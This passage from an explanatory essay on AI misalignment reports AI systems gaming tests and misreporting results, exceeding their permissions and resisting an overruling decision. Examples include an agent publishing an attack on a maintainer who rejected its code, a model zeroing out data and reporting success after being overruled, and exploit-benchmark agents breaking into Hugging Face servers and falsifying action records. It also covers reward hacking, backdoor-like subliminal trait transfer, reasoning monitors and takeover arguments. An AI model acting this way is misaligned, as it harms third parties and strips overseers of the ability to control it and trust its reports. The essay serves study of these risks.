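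But AI agents have also put pressure on people outside laboratories. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a free software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published an article attacking him to make him change his mind. This was milder than blackmail, and we can't judge from one case how common such behaviour is, but no researcher had designed the situation to provoke it.

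### How newer models score

Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has resorted to blackmail in the blackmail test. This is a big improvement on Opus 4, but the test has become less informative. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail afterwards, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Newer models' pretraining data may also have included descriptions of the test. Kutasov and colleagues used older models partly to avoid this.

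Their results suggest that learning to pass the tests doesn't explain all of the improvement. When they trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in similar scenarios, its average misalignment rate across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. They got equally good results from a much smaller set of conversations in which the *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These conversations are quite unlike the tests, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to other situations.

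Lynch and colleagues' 2026 follow-up covers newer models from six developers, but it examines other kinds of misbehaviour and gives no new blackmail rates. In one scenario, an AI company is about to remove patterns related to introspection from a model. The AI agent running the experiment has objected, and its manager has overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 trials and concealed it in 11. In one of those 11, it replaced the data for the procedure with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded. Kimi K2.6 concealed something once, and the other ten models never did, though most sometimes interfered openly.

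Lynch and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models, because they searched for situations that would provoke misbehaviour, partly by trying them on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini also wrote in 12 of the 20 trials that it might be in a test. By the statistical method they used, a model that concealed nothing in 20 trials could still conceal something up to about 16% of the time.

### Changing how AI appears in the training text

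If models learn from stories how an AI is supposed to behave, writing about dangerous AI could make AI more dangerous. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens.

One version trained on ordinary text. For another, the researchers filtered out most documents about AI, including fiction about sinister machines such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two versions trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of documents written by language models. In one version's added documents, AIs behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and in the other's they behaved well.

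Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of questions, each with a short scenario and two choices. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. In every question, the harmful choice would help with many different goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The extra documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 tested whether the effect would extend to situations that the documents did not cover.

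The table gives the share of harmful choices before any post-training.

| Pretraining text | Situations the extra documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would pick the harmful option half the time. The model trained on ordinary text picked it somewhat less often, so it showed little preference either way. Adding documents about bad AIs raised the rate only to about half, and had no effect in the other set of situations. Removing most writing about AI from the training data reduced harmful choices in both sets, which is better evidence that what people normally write about AI makes models behave worse.

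Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. For the situations the documents covered, the training was a little like giving the model the answers in advance, since there were almost 3,000 documents for each question. But the improvement was just as large in situations they didn't cover. This was a fairly easy test of wider effects, because every question had the same two-choice format and was written by the same model, Claude Opus 4.5.

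Post-training reduced the differences but did not remove them. Tice and colleagues trained all four versions on the same example conversations and comparisons between better and worse answers. When they instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary version still made the harmful choice 34% of the time, and the one trained on good examples did so 9% of the time.

The version trained on bad examples, however, now behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has a clear idea of it. In other versions, where the bad examples came only towards the end of pretraining, the harm survived post-training. Whether stories about evil AI produce evil AI therefore depends partly on when they appear in training and on what developers do next.

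Developers could use this method without training a new model from scratch. When Tice and colleagues added the good examples only in the last 1% of training before post-training, the finished model made the harmful choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples ran throughout. The drawback was a drop of two to four percentage points in average scores on tests of general ability.

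### A source of motives that developers can edit

AI never evolved a drive to survive, but a network can learn something similar from human writing, along with ideas about revenge, domination and what a threatened machine would do. Training on human data can therefore reintroduce the conflict of aims between AI and humans that it might seem to prevent. But developers can also add training text that steers a model's motives away from that conflict.

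They can do this without removing every AI villain from the training data. In many of Tice and colleagues' examples of good behavior, the AI considers a harmful action and decides against it. A model that has read about almost no AIs in such situations, good or bad, may not learn what is wrong with the harmful choice. Kutasov and colleagues' success with examples that give reasons also suggests that models benefit from seeing why a choice is right or wrong.

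The fine-tuning experiments show what can happen to a large model, but they exaggerate how easily it happens, because their training sets often consist entirely of bad examples. Commercial training would mix a few bad examples with many good ones. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment when only a small part of the training set was harmful, and they could reverse the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code by training it further on fewer than 200 examples of secure code. Both findings call for caution, because Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can pass the usual tests and still turn hostile when a prompt resembles the bad examples.

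Tice and colleagues' models are far smaller than commercial ones, and they were tested on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than working for days with access to a company's computers. Their training did not include reinforcement learning that rewards a model for solving problems, which AI companies now use heavily. The good examples also failed to protect models against emergent misalignment. Anthropic's work is closer to practice because it used the company's commercial models and the benefit of the stories and documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

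## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: agents trained by trial and reward

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers while trying to pass a test. The agents had been trained with reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues did not use in their experiments. If training on human text makes AI systems behave roughly as people do, we need to know how much of that effect remains when much of their training is by trial and reward.

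### From a test to an attack

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran on isolated virtual computers with no internet access and no permitted way to contact each other. OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards it uses for released products, because it wanted to see what the models could do.

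The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

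OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. The next day, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a place where other agents could read its messages, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

On 10 July an agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents broke into the company's servers the next day, and about 700 of them took part. They ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR thinks some outside process ended them but doesn't know which. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

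### What the agents wanted

METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment, and an agent could have several motives. Ninety-seven wanted information about the program that would score their work, or access to it. Eighty-nine sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 wanted credentials or computers that might be generally useful, and 21 wanted to help other agents. These figures are rough, because METR had no time to check them closely and relied for its analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

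The agents were interested in scoring because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they got each flag, a conclusion they had drawn from the research paper on ExploitGym. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without doing the task. They then spent days looking for ways to make a false solution look genuine, and hoped to find clues on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the agents could have handed in their flags on the first night and passed.

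Nothing in this suggests a wish to hurt Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's own account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's evidence contradicts Fortune's own conclusion that the AI did not know it was hacking. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One acknowledged this and carried on, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

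### Imitating people and being paid for results

A model trained to imitate people tends to do what they do, but training it on reward shifts its behaviour towards whatever scores well. A small calculation shows how different the resulting behaviour can be.

Suppose honest work passes a programming test 60% of the time, cheating passes it every time, and 1% of human programmers would cheat. Let q be the probability that a model cheats. If developers train it to imitate the programmers, its average loss is

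L(q) = −0.01 × ln q − 0.99 × ln(1 − q)

This is lowest when q is 0.01, so the model learns to cheat as often as people do. If they train it on its test results instead, its expected score is

E(q) = 0.6 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 0.6 + 0.4q

This is highest when q is 1, so training pushes the model towards cheating every time. Nobody has to ask for cheating or even think of it. The result is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in a way the test's makers did not intend. A decade ago, for example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle around collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

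One remedy is a better scorer. If it catches more than 40% of cheats and gives them no reward, honest work earns more on average than cheating on this test. But if the task is impossible, honest work earns nothing, so cheating earns more unless the scorer catches it every time. The other remedy is to give some reward for reporting that the task can't be done.

Human data still matters, because rewards can only reinforce what a model tries. A model that has read a lot of human writing knows many ways to cheat, but may also be reluctant to use them. If it occasionally cheats and gets away with it, the reward makes it less reluctant.

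ExploitGym was a test, so its scores did not train the agents that took it. They had formed their habits earlier. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the internal model and found that elaborate cheating had become more common as the run went on, and that training had reinforced it. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software obtained the original and copied it. The agent briefly questioned whether this was allowed, then wrote "We just need solve. Fine." and received a high reward.

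The agents also struggled to give up on hard tasks. Before the incident, there were 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on their message board.

### How cheating spreads, and why permission helps

Learning to cheat on tests can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that had loopholes. Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs* that the models that learned to exploit the loopholes also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share their developers' aims. The effect resembles the hostility that followed training on insecure code, but these models were rewarded for their own attempts rather than trained to copy bad examples. MacDiarmid and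 colleagues had given them hints about the loopholes, so the study doesn't show how often a model would find them unaided.

The most reliable remedy was to tell the model during training that exploiting the loopholes was acceptable, a method researchers call *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to wider misbehaviour.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that a correct program would fail and a cheat could pass. The models that learned to cheat eventually did so nearly every time. Jose and Stastny then gave them unrelated scenarios, including one in which an AI trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. The cheating models misbehaved more than models that had never learned to cheat,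 but models that had permission to cheat behaved about as well as those that never learned. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from permission, so whether it helps may depend on the model or the details of the training.

The persona selection model can explain why permission would help, just as it can when a user asks for insecure code. On this account, the AI learns to cheat from reward, and human text determines what sort of character the cheating implies. So human data still affects the AI during reinforcement learning, in this case harmfully.

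Jose and Stastny also tried to remove the association between cheating and bad character. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. When they questioned the model, it expressed this view, and it defended the view in debates. Yet after learning to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, with runs scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Other documents linked cheating to particular ethical opinions that had no previous connection with it, and these did shape the model's later behaviour as intended. It seems easier to add an association than to overwrite one that the model learned from people.

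These experiments used very little reinforcement learning, only 24 rounds of adjustment in Jose and Stastny's case, so they can't show whether human associations would survive a long commercial training run. Inoculation also would not have prevented the break-in, because the cheating itself did the damage in July, and inoculation limits only the other effects that come with cheating.

### Byrnes's case for expecting ruthlessness

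The most pessimistic view of reward training comes from Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn somewhat as brains do, argues that random actions would never achieve something as difficult as founding a successful company or inventing a new science, so a system needs some way to find the rare actions that do. He thinks only two ways work in practice. The system can imitate people who already know what to do, or it can search for actions that bring about an outcome it is set to pursue.

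Byrnes argues that current language models get almost all of their ability from imitation, and that they are fairly mild because the people they imitate are. A system that searches for outcomes lacks this restraint. If its objective is to make a person happy, forcibly drugging them is one solution. If its developers penalise lying, it learns to avoid getting caught.

Byrnes then argues that imitation can't take AI all the way to superintelligence. He imagines millions of AIs sealed in a box with a simulated world for thousands of years. Humans in a similar position, with no teachers, went from the Stone Age to modern industry. To match them, the AIs would have to keep learning from their own ideas and have some way to sort the good ones from the bad, or their errors would accumulate. Byrnes claims that this sorting would have to depend on results. After enough centuries, nearly everything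 the AIs knew would have been selected this way, and the influence of the original human text would have faded.

He doubts that language models can learn like this, and expects superintelligence to come from some other kind of AI. But if developers did build language models that could, he would expect those models to become ruthless too, unless someone first invented a way to prevent it.

### Would the human starting point last?

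Humans are the obvious counterexample, because they pursue outcomes well enough to have built a civilisation, yet most of them are not sociopaths. Byrnes accepts this and attributes it to evolved social instincts. He thinks there is probably a way to give AI something equivalent, though nobody yet knows how, and his claim is about what happens if developers don't find it.

Several people who replied to the essay expected a good character to last longer than he does. One thought it more than 50% likely that developers could keep AIs decent by continuing to train their character alongside everything else, so that the human influence would never fade completely. This commenter added that people interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often strengthens those values, and that an AI with a good character might do the same. That is plausible, but character training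 needs someone to judge whether the character is good. If the judge can be fooled, a model could learn to seem decent, just as it learns to seem to have solved a problem.

Another commenter argued that ruthlessness is a poor strategy when others are watching closely. Someone who exploited friends at every safe opportunity would eventually lose them, because people are good at reading each other. Developers can watch an AI even more closely, because they can record everything it does, examine its network and rerun a situation with changes. Byrnes replied that a capable enough AI would work out what its overseers were looking for, and that if developers trained it on what their inspections found, they would be teaching it to hide its thoughts.

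When someone asked what would change his mind, Byrnes gave examples that would at least confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a company got a decent AI using only rewards, without pretraining. He would probably be confused if a model stayed decent after so much reward training that its written reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language.

By that standard, the agents of July 2026 are not a clear test of his theory. Their reasoning was clipped but recognisably English, full of swearing and capital letters, so human text still clearly influenced them. Much of their behaviour also doesn't fit a system that cares only about its own score. METR found that agents usually shared discoveries freely, even when this didn't help with their own task. Some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for the others, though often after concluding that their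 own chances were already ruined.

The agents still showed scruples at times. One suggested to the group that they email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea, even though the group was already using a computer it had broken into. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as authorisation and continued.

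People who give in to pressure from colleagues behave much like this. The resemblance may be partly accidental, since OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams and thinks the unauthorised messages grew out of that training. Still, these agents could recognise that they were doing something wrong. Some refused to take part, but most carried on anyway. Human text had taught them the relevant values, but those values were too weak to outweigh the drive to finish the task.

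Byrnes could answer that this is what a halfway stage would look like. Elaborate cheating and serious unauthorised communication both became more frequent during the training run OpenAI examined, which gives him some support. We cannot tell from a single run whether the trend would continue or whether better scoring would reverse it.

### What people noticed, and when

Unlike the gorillas' ancestors, OpenAI could watch its AI agents and intervene. The dates below, from OpenAI and METR, show how well this worked in 2026.

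| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents during training | No response |
| Late May | Gained internet access without permission | A team at OpenAI noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp how much agents were communicating |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded an internal system until it failed | OpenAI closed one security hole, rebuilt the system and resumed its tests |
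| 8 July | Set up the main message board | No response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out, and announced the attack on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Took control of a research cluster at OpenAI | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and trace the attack to its own agents |

OpenAI's alarm went off eight days after the break-in began, by which time Hugging Face had already dealt with the intruders. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked for the stolen credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several signs of models escaping their test environments and had failed to act on others.

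OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software surrounding the public version of ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during ExploitGym. OpenAI made these estimates itself, when it already knew what to look for, and METR did not assess them.

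One earlier design decision did help. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning, so training gives them little incentive to disguise it. The agents put a lot of effort into falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records METR studied contain small experiments in doing so. But they showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, and investigators could read their motives there. Byrnes expects developers to destroy this kind of evidence if they start training on it.

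After the incident, OpenAI locked away the internal model and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. After the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also expanding training that rewards models for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely, which addresses the incentive created by impossible tasks.

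The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents of this kind across the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to trace the motives behind the most serious ones back to training.

### A rival species or a badly specified task?

The tasks had faults. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and OpenAI gave agents days to work on them with no good way to stop. But the instructions clearly told each agent to use only the intended weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. The agents understood these instructions and put enormous effort into getting around them. The more important fault was in their earlier training, which had rewarded them for results without reliably checking how they got them. Removing the impossible tasks would probably have prevented this attack, but agents with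 the same habits would eventually have met another impossible task.

A badly specified reward can still produce the kind of conflict in which humans displaced other apes. People cleared forests because they wanted the land, not out of ill will towards gorillas, and the agents attacked Hugging Face because it seemed to have something useful. Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample sought credentials or computers for general purposes, as instrumental convergence predicts, and this required no survival instinct. The agents were also able to defeat the security of more than one company.

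The agents could not carry on without human help. They ran on OpenAI's machines, with limits on how long they could work, and hundreds of them stopped at once when something ended their processes. Nobody could have shut down early humans that way. Because OpenAI still controlled the computers, it could lock the model away, change how it trains the next one, and recover from the incident. But the agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July, before anyone at the company had connected them with the attack.

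## Claude's part in building its successors

People could correct OpenAI's training after the Hugging Face break-in because they were still building its models themselves. At Anthropic, Claude already does much of this work. Anthropic has published detailed figures on this, and in November 2026 outside researchers reported on how much Claude is speeding up the company's progress.

### How much of the work Claude does

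Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's own software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure may be slightly too low, because other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. But the number of lines Claude wrote is a poor guide to who is in charge, because a programmer can tell Claude what to write and throw away half the results without typing any of the lines that are kept.

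Anthropic also rates AI's role in its research and development on a scale from Epoch AI, an independent research group. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work reached AL5, where the AI would also find the problem and put its solution into use.

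When Claude "leads" a task, a person has still asked for it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, and any overrating of Claude's contribution would have raised the figure.

### How much faster Anthropic is moving

If Claude were doing most of the work that matters, Anthropic's progress should have become much faster. The company's warning threshold is AI doubling the pace of progress. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in August the company did not believe its models had reached this threshold. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its own successor.) In September, the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

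METR then published a higher figure after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, including test scores for unreleased models. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

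This is the best evidence so far that AI has roughly doubled the pace, but it is not conclusive. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models, and that most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

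Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In informal polls they thought the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), partly because people answered with little effort. But large gains for individuals can also produce modest gains overall. If a share p of a project becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole project speeds up by

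S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, from computing. Suppose writing code takes half of a project's time and Claude makes it eight times faster. The whole project is then 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, starts from the overall doubling and estimates the increase in research labour it implies. AI improves through more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to account for all of the acceleration, so they must be arriving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the estimates are uncertain. She then assumes that finding better methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, so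 labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Since researchers find the easy improvements first, she thinks the figure may now be about 10 times.

Her result is close to what the staff reported, but it depends heavily on the starting figure. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 and the same assumptions, labour would have to increase only about threefold, before allowing for harder problems. People could still choose what the labour is for even if it increased tenfold.

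### Two papers that the experts rejected

The clearest evidence that AI still needs people to direct it comes from a test outside the companies. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, one on controlling a language model's personas and the other on detecting when a model for tables of data receives data unlike its training data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded what the agents wrote.

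The papers scored 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". But the agents did all the engineering themselves, repairing broken servers, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors.

The agents lacked judgement. They began with ideas much like the original authors', then abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. AI reviewers kept identifying serious flaws, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that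 model failed in much the same ways.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Anthropic's newer models may also do better. To test judgement, the company took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen badly, and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the models' suggestions with the human's choice. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 127 other cases, where the human had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

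Anthropic argues that poor judgement may not hold AI back much, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies requires open-ended research. If very little does, the agents' failures are much less reassuring about whether people will still build the next Claude than about whether they will still write academic papers.

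### Fewer human choices in each new model

People can lose influence over AI without deciding to give it up. For example, a researcher might ask Claude to make a training program faster. Claude tries many changes and keeps those that work, so the researcher has chosen the goal but not the design. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, Claude Mythos Preview has already made a small training program about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

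AI has also begun to help with post-training. Kirgis and colleagues mention OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. An AI that chooses the practice tasks and scoring rules influences the values the new model learns, even if each choice is minor and a person approves the final result.

People also see little of the work directly. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month. An automated monitor checked each action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged around 100,000 records a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. Sending people only the most urgent cases may be a sensible use of their time, but it works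 only if the automated systems identify urgent cases correctly.

The other way people lose influence is through training text. Tice and colleagues made models behave better by training them on documents about well-behaved AIs, which language models had written. People can still read such text and remove anything harmful, but a model can also pass on traits that no reader would find in the text.

### Owls in lists of numbers

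Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything but the numbers from its output and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning.

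Harmful traits spread in the same way. The researchers trained a model on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then had it write lists of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained a copy of the original model on the remaining lists. That copy gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, while the original model never did.

A toy model with two adjustable numbers, a and b, shows how this can happen. Both start at 0. The model's liking for owls is b, and it writes the value of a + b in a list. Someone trains one copy, the teacher, to like owls by raising its b to 1, so it writes 1 instead of 0. A second copy, the student, learns to write 1 too. Gradient descent raises a and b equally, because they affect the list equally, and stops when both are 0.5. The student's liking for owls has risen from 0 to 0.5, although its training data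 contained only the number 1.

This works because the two copies started out the same. If a model's liking for owls had depended on some other number, learning to write 1 would not have changed it. Cloud and colleagues likewise found that traits generally did not pass between models built on different base models. They also proved that when a student and teacher share a starting point, under certain conditions, a small step towards imitating the teacher's output on any data cannot move the student further from the teacher.

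A company that trains its next model from scratch would therefore probably avoid this effect, though the new model could still pick up habits that are visible in the text. A company that keeps training the same network on text from earlier versions is at greater risk. The experiments used training sets that came entirely from one model, so we can't tell from them how strong the effect would be in the mixed data used to train commercial models. But they show that a developer could read every line of a training set and still miss a trait it passes on.

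### AI researchers working on alignment

AI might also look after human aims better than people do. Human developers rewarded the habits that led to the Hugging Face attack, and no person can read a billion decisions or a network's billions of numbers. Alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the aims people intend, could benefit from adding many AIs as researchers, since they don't get tired.

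In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on one such problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor for the score was how well the weak supervisor performed alone. The ceiling was how well the strong model performed when it trained on correct answers. The measure of success was the share of the gap that a method closed:

share closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

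For instance, if the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a result of 70 would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of the actual gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. They proposed the ideas, designed all the experiments and shared their findings with each other.

The agents' methods did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which made it much easier for the agents to tell when they were making progress. Nobody has a comparable way to score whether a successor is honest when it could get away with lying. An agent that instead relies on a judge's opinion may produce a successor that only looks honest.

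The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues dropped claims that would have been easier to advertise when the experiments counted against those claims, and the researchers found no significant reward hacking. This is encouraging because an assistant with mediocre ideas can still be useful for safety research if it reports honestly. But in a sample week in July, Anthropic gave safety a relatively small share of its effort, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and 12% of the power used for research that AI carried out. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that these figures are conservative, because work that helped safety and capability equally counted as capability.

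### Whose aims foresight serves

Boudry and Friederich expect intelligent systems to design their successors with foresight instead of leaving them to blind selection. Foresight makes it easier to build a successor that fits the builder's aims. If Claude wants an honest successor, it could spot a scoring rule that rewards flattery and replace that rule, perhaps before any human noticed.

If Claude cared a little too much about finishing tasks, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, it might see a successor that stops to ask permission as faulty and adjust the training until the successor no longer stops. Blind selection might have removed this flaw by chance, but Claude can plan ahead and would preserve it on purpose, without any ill will towards people.

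An AI with unwanted aims would also face the problem human developers face now, which is how to reliably give a new AI the aims they intend. If it couldn't do this, it would have a reason not to build a successor. That might slow AI development for a while, but it wouldn't put people back in charge, and an AI that solved the problem would lose this reason to wait.

Anthropic worries that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as models build their successors. Suppose each new model has a 2% chance of acquiring a serious flaw in its aims, and every later model inherits it. The chance that the latest model is flawed reaches 18% after ten models and about half after 35. If a separate check catches nine out of ten new flaws before they spread, the chance after 35 models is about 7%. The check has to be separate from the models it examines because a flawed model may not classify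 its own flaw as an error.

### How long people remain the builders

People at Anthropic no longer write most of the company's code, but they still set its goals and decide which results to trust. In a reply to METR that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding, among other things, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In this sense, people still build AI on purpose, even when they don't write the code themselves.

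Nobody knows how long people will remain the main builders of AI. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that finding. Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation of compounding progress leads to superintelligence within a year. Experts at a workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI* disagreed about how likely such rapid acceleration is. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It would be unwise to count on people keeping the main role for more than a few years, although AI's poor research judgement could keep them necessary for longer.

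People can hand over the work of building AI models without losing control, provided they can still recognise a bad successor and refuse to use it. Judging successors is also the hardest part of the work for people to keep up with. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes so much of the code. Anthropic also has Claude check proposed changes, which catches some mistakes that people miss. But a company competing to release the next model will be tempted to rush or skip human review.

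## Power, chips and labour: who depends on whom

Claude can help build the next Claude only while people keep its computers running. Since June 2026, Anthropic has rented some of those computers at Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Anyone who controls the electricity there can stop every AI in the building. No other ape had this kind of control over early humans, who found their own food. But this control protects people only while they have it and are willing to use it.

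### What keeps Colossus 2 running

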